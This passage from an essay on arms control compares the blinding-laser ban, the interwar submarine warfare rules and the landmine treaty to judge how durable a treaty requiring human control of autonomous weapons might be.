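Earlier treaties give some idea of how long a rule about human control might last. In 1995 the members of the conventional weapons treaty banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies did not yet depend on such weapons, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The ban has no inspection system, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since. Armies gave up little, because they had other ways to disable soldiers and could keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people.

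The rules on submarine warfare agreed between the world wars failed. Under a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan accepted these rules. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, and the merchant ship might have a gun or call for help by radio. Germany abandoned the rules step by step after the war began in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

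Survivors and missing ships made violations hard to hide, but countries already fighting for survival had little more to lose by breaking the rule. In terms of the compliance condition, p was close to 100%, but L was smaller than G.

The 1997 landmine ban had more success. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that joined are still in the treaty. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia's neighbours had more reason to want mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 and left between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

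The five states that left the treaty did not have to cheat, because a member can withdraw with six months' notice unless it is at war when the six months end. The compliance condition leaves out withdrawal, which probably harms a government less than getting caught cheating would.

| Rule | What states gave up | Could others see a violation? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Little | Probably, after widespread use | Held, as far as is known |
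| Submarine warfare (1930 and 1936) | The submarine's main advantage | Yes | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Landmines (1997) | Little for most members, more for Russia's neighbours after 2022 | Often | Most members stayed, but five left |

The rules lasted when countries gave up little by obeying them, and failed when a country thought obeying them might lose it a war. Three cases can't prove this, but they suggest that the military value of what a rule forbids matters more than how easily violations can be detected. By this measure, the promise about nuclear launch looks more like the ban on blinding lasers. A rule requiring human approval for every drone strike looks more like the submarine rules, especially if jamming makes approval impossible.

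A narrower treaty than the one the Red Cross wants might last longer. It could, for example, allow automatic defence against missiles and forbid only weapons that hunt people. Armies fighting infantry might still find those weapons too useful to give up, and they could start using them again faster than they could landmines. Finland needed new mines after it left the landmine ban because it had destroyed its stockpile, but a country that left a treaty on human control might only need to change the software in drones it already had.
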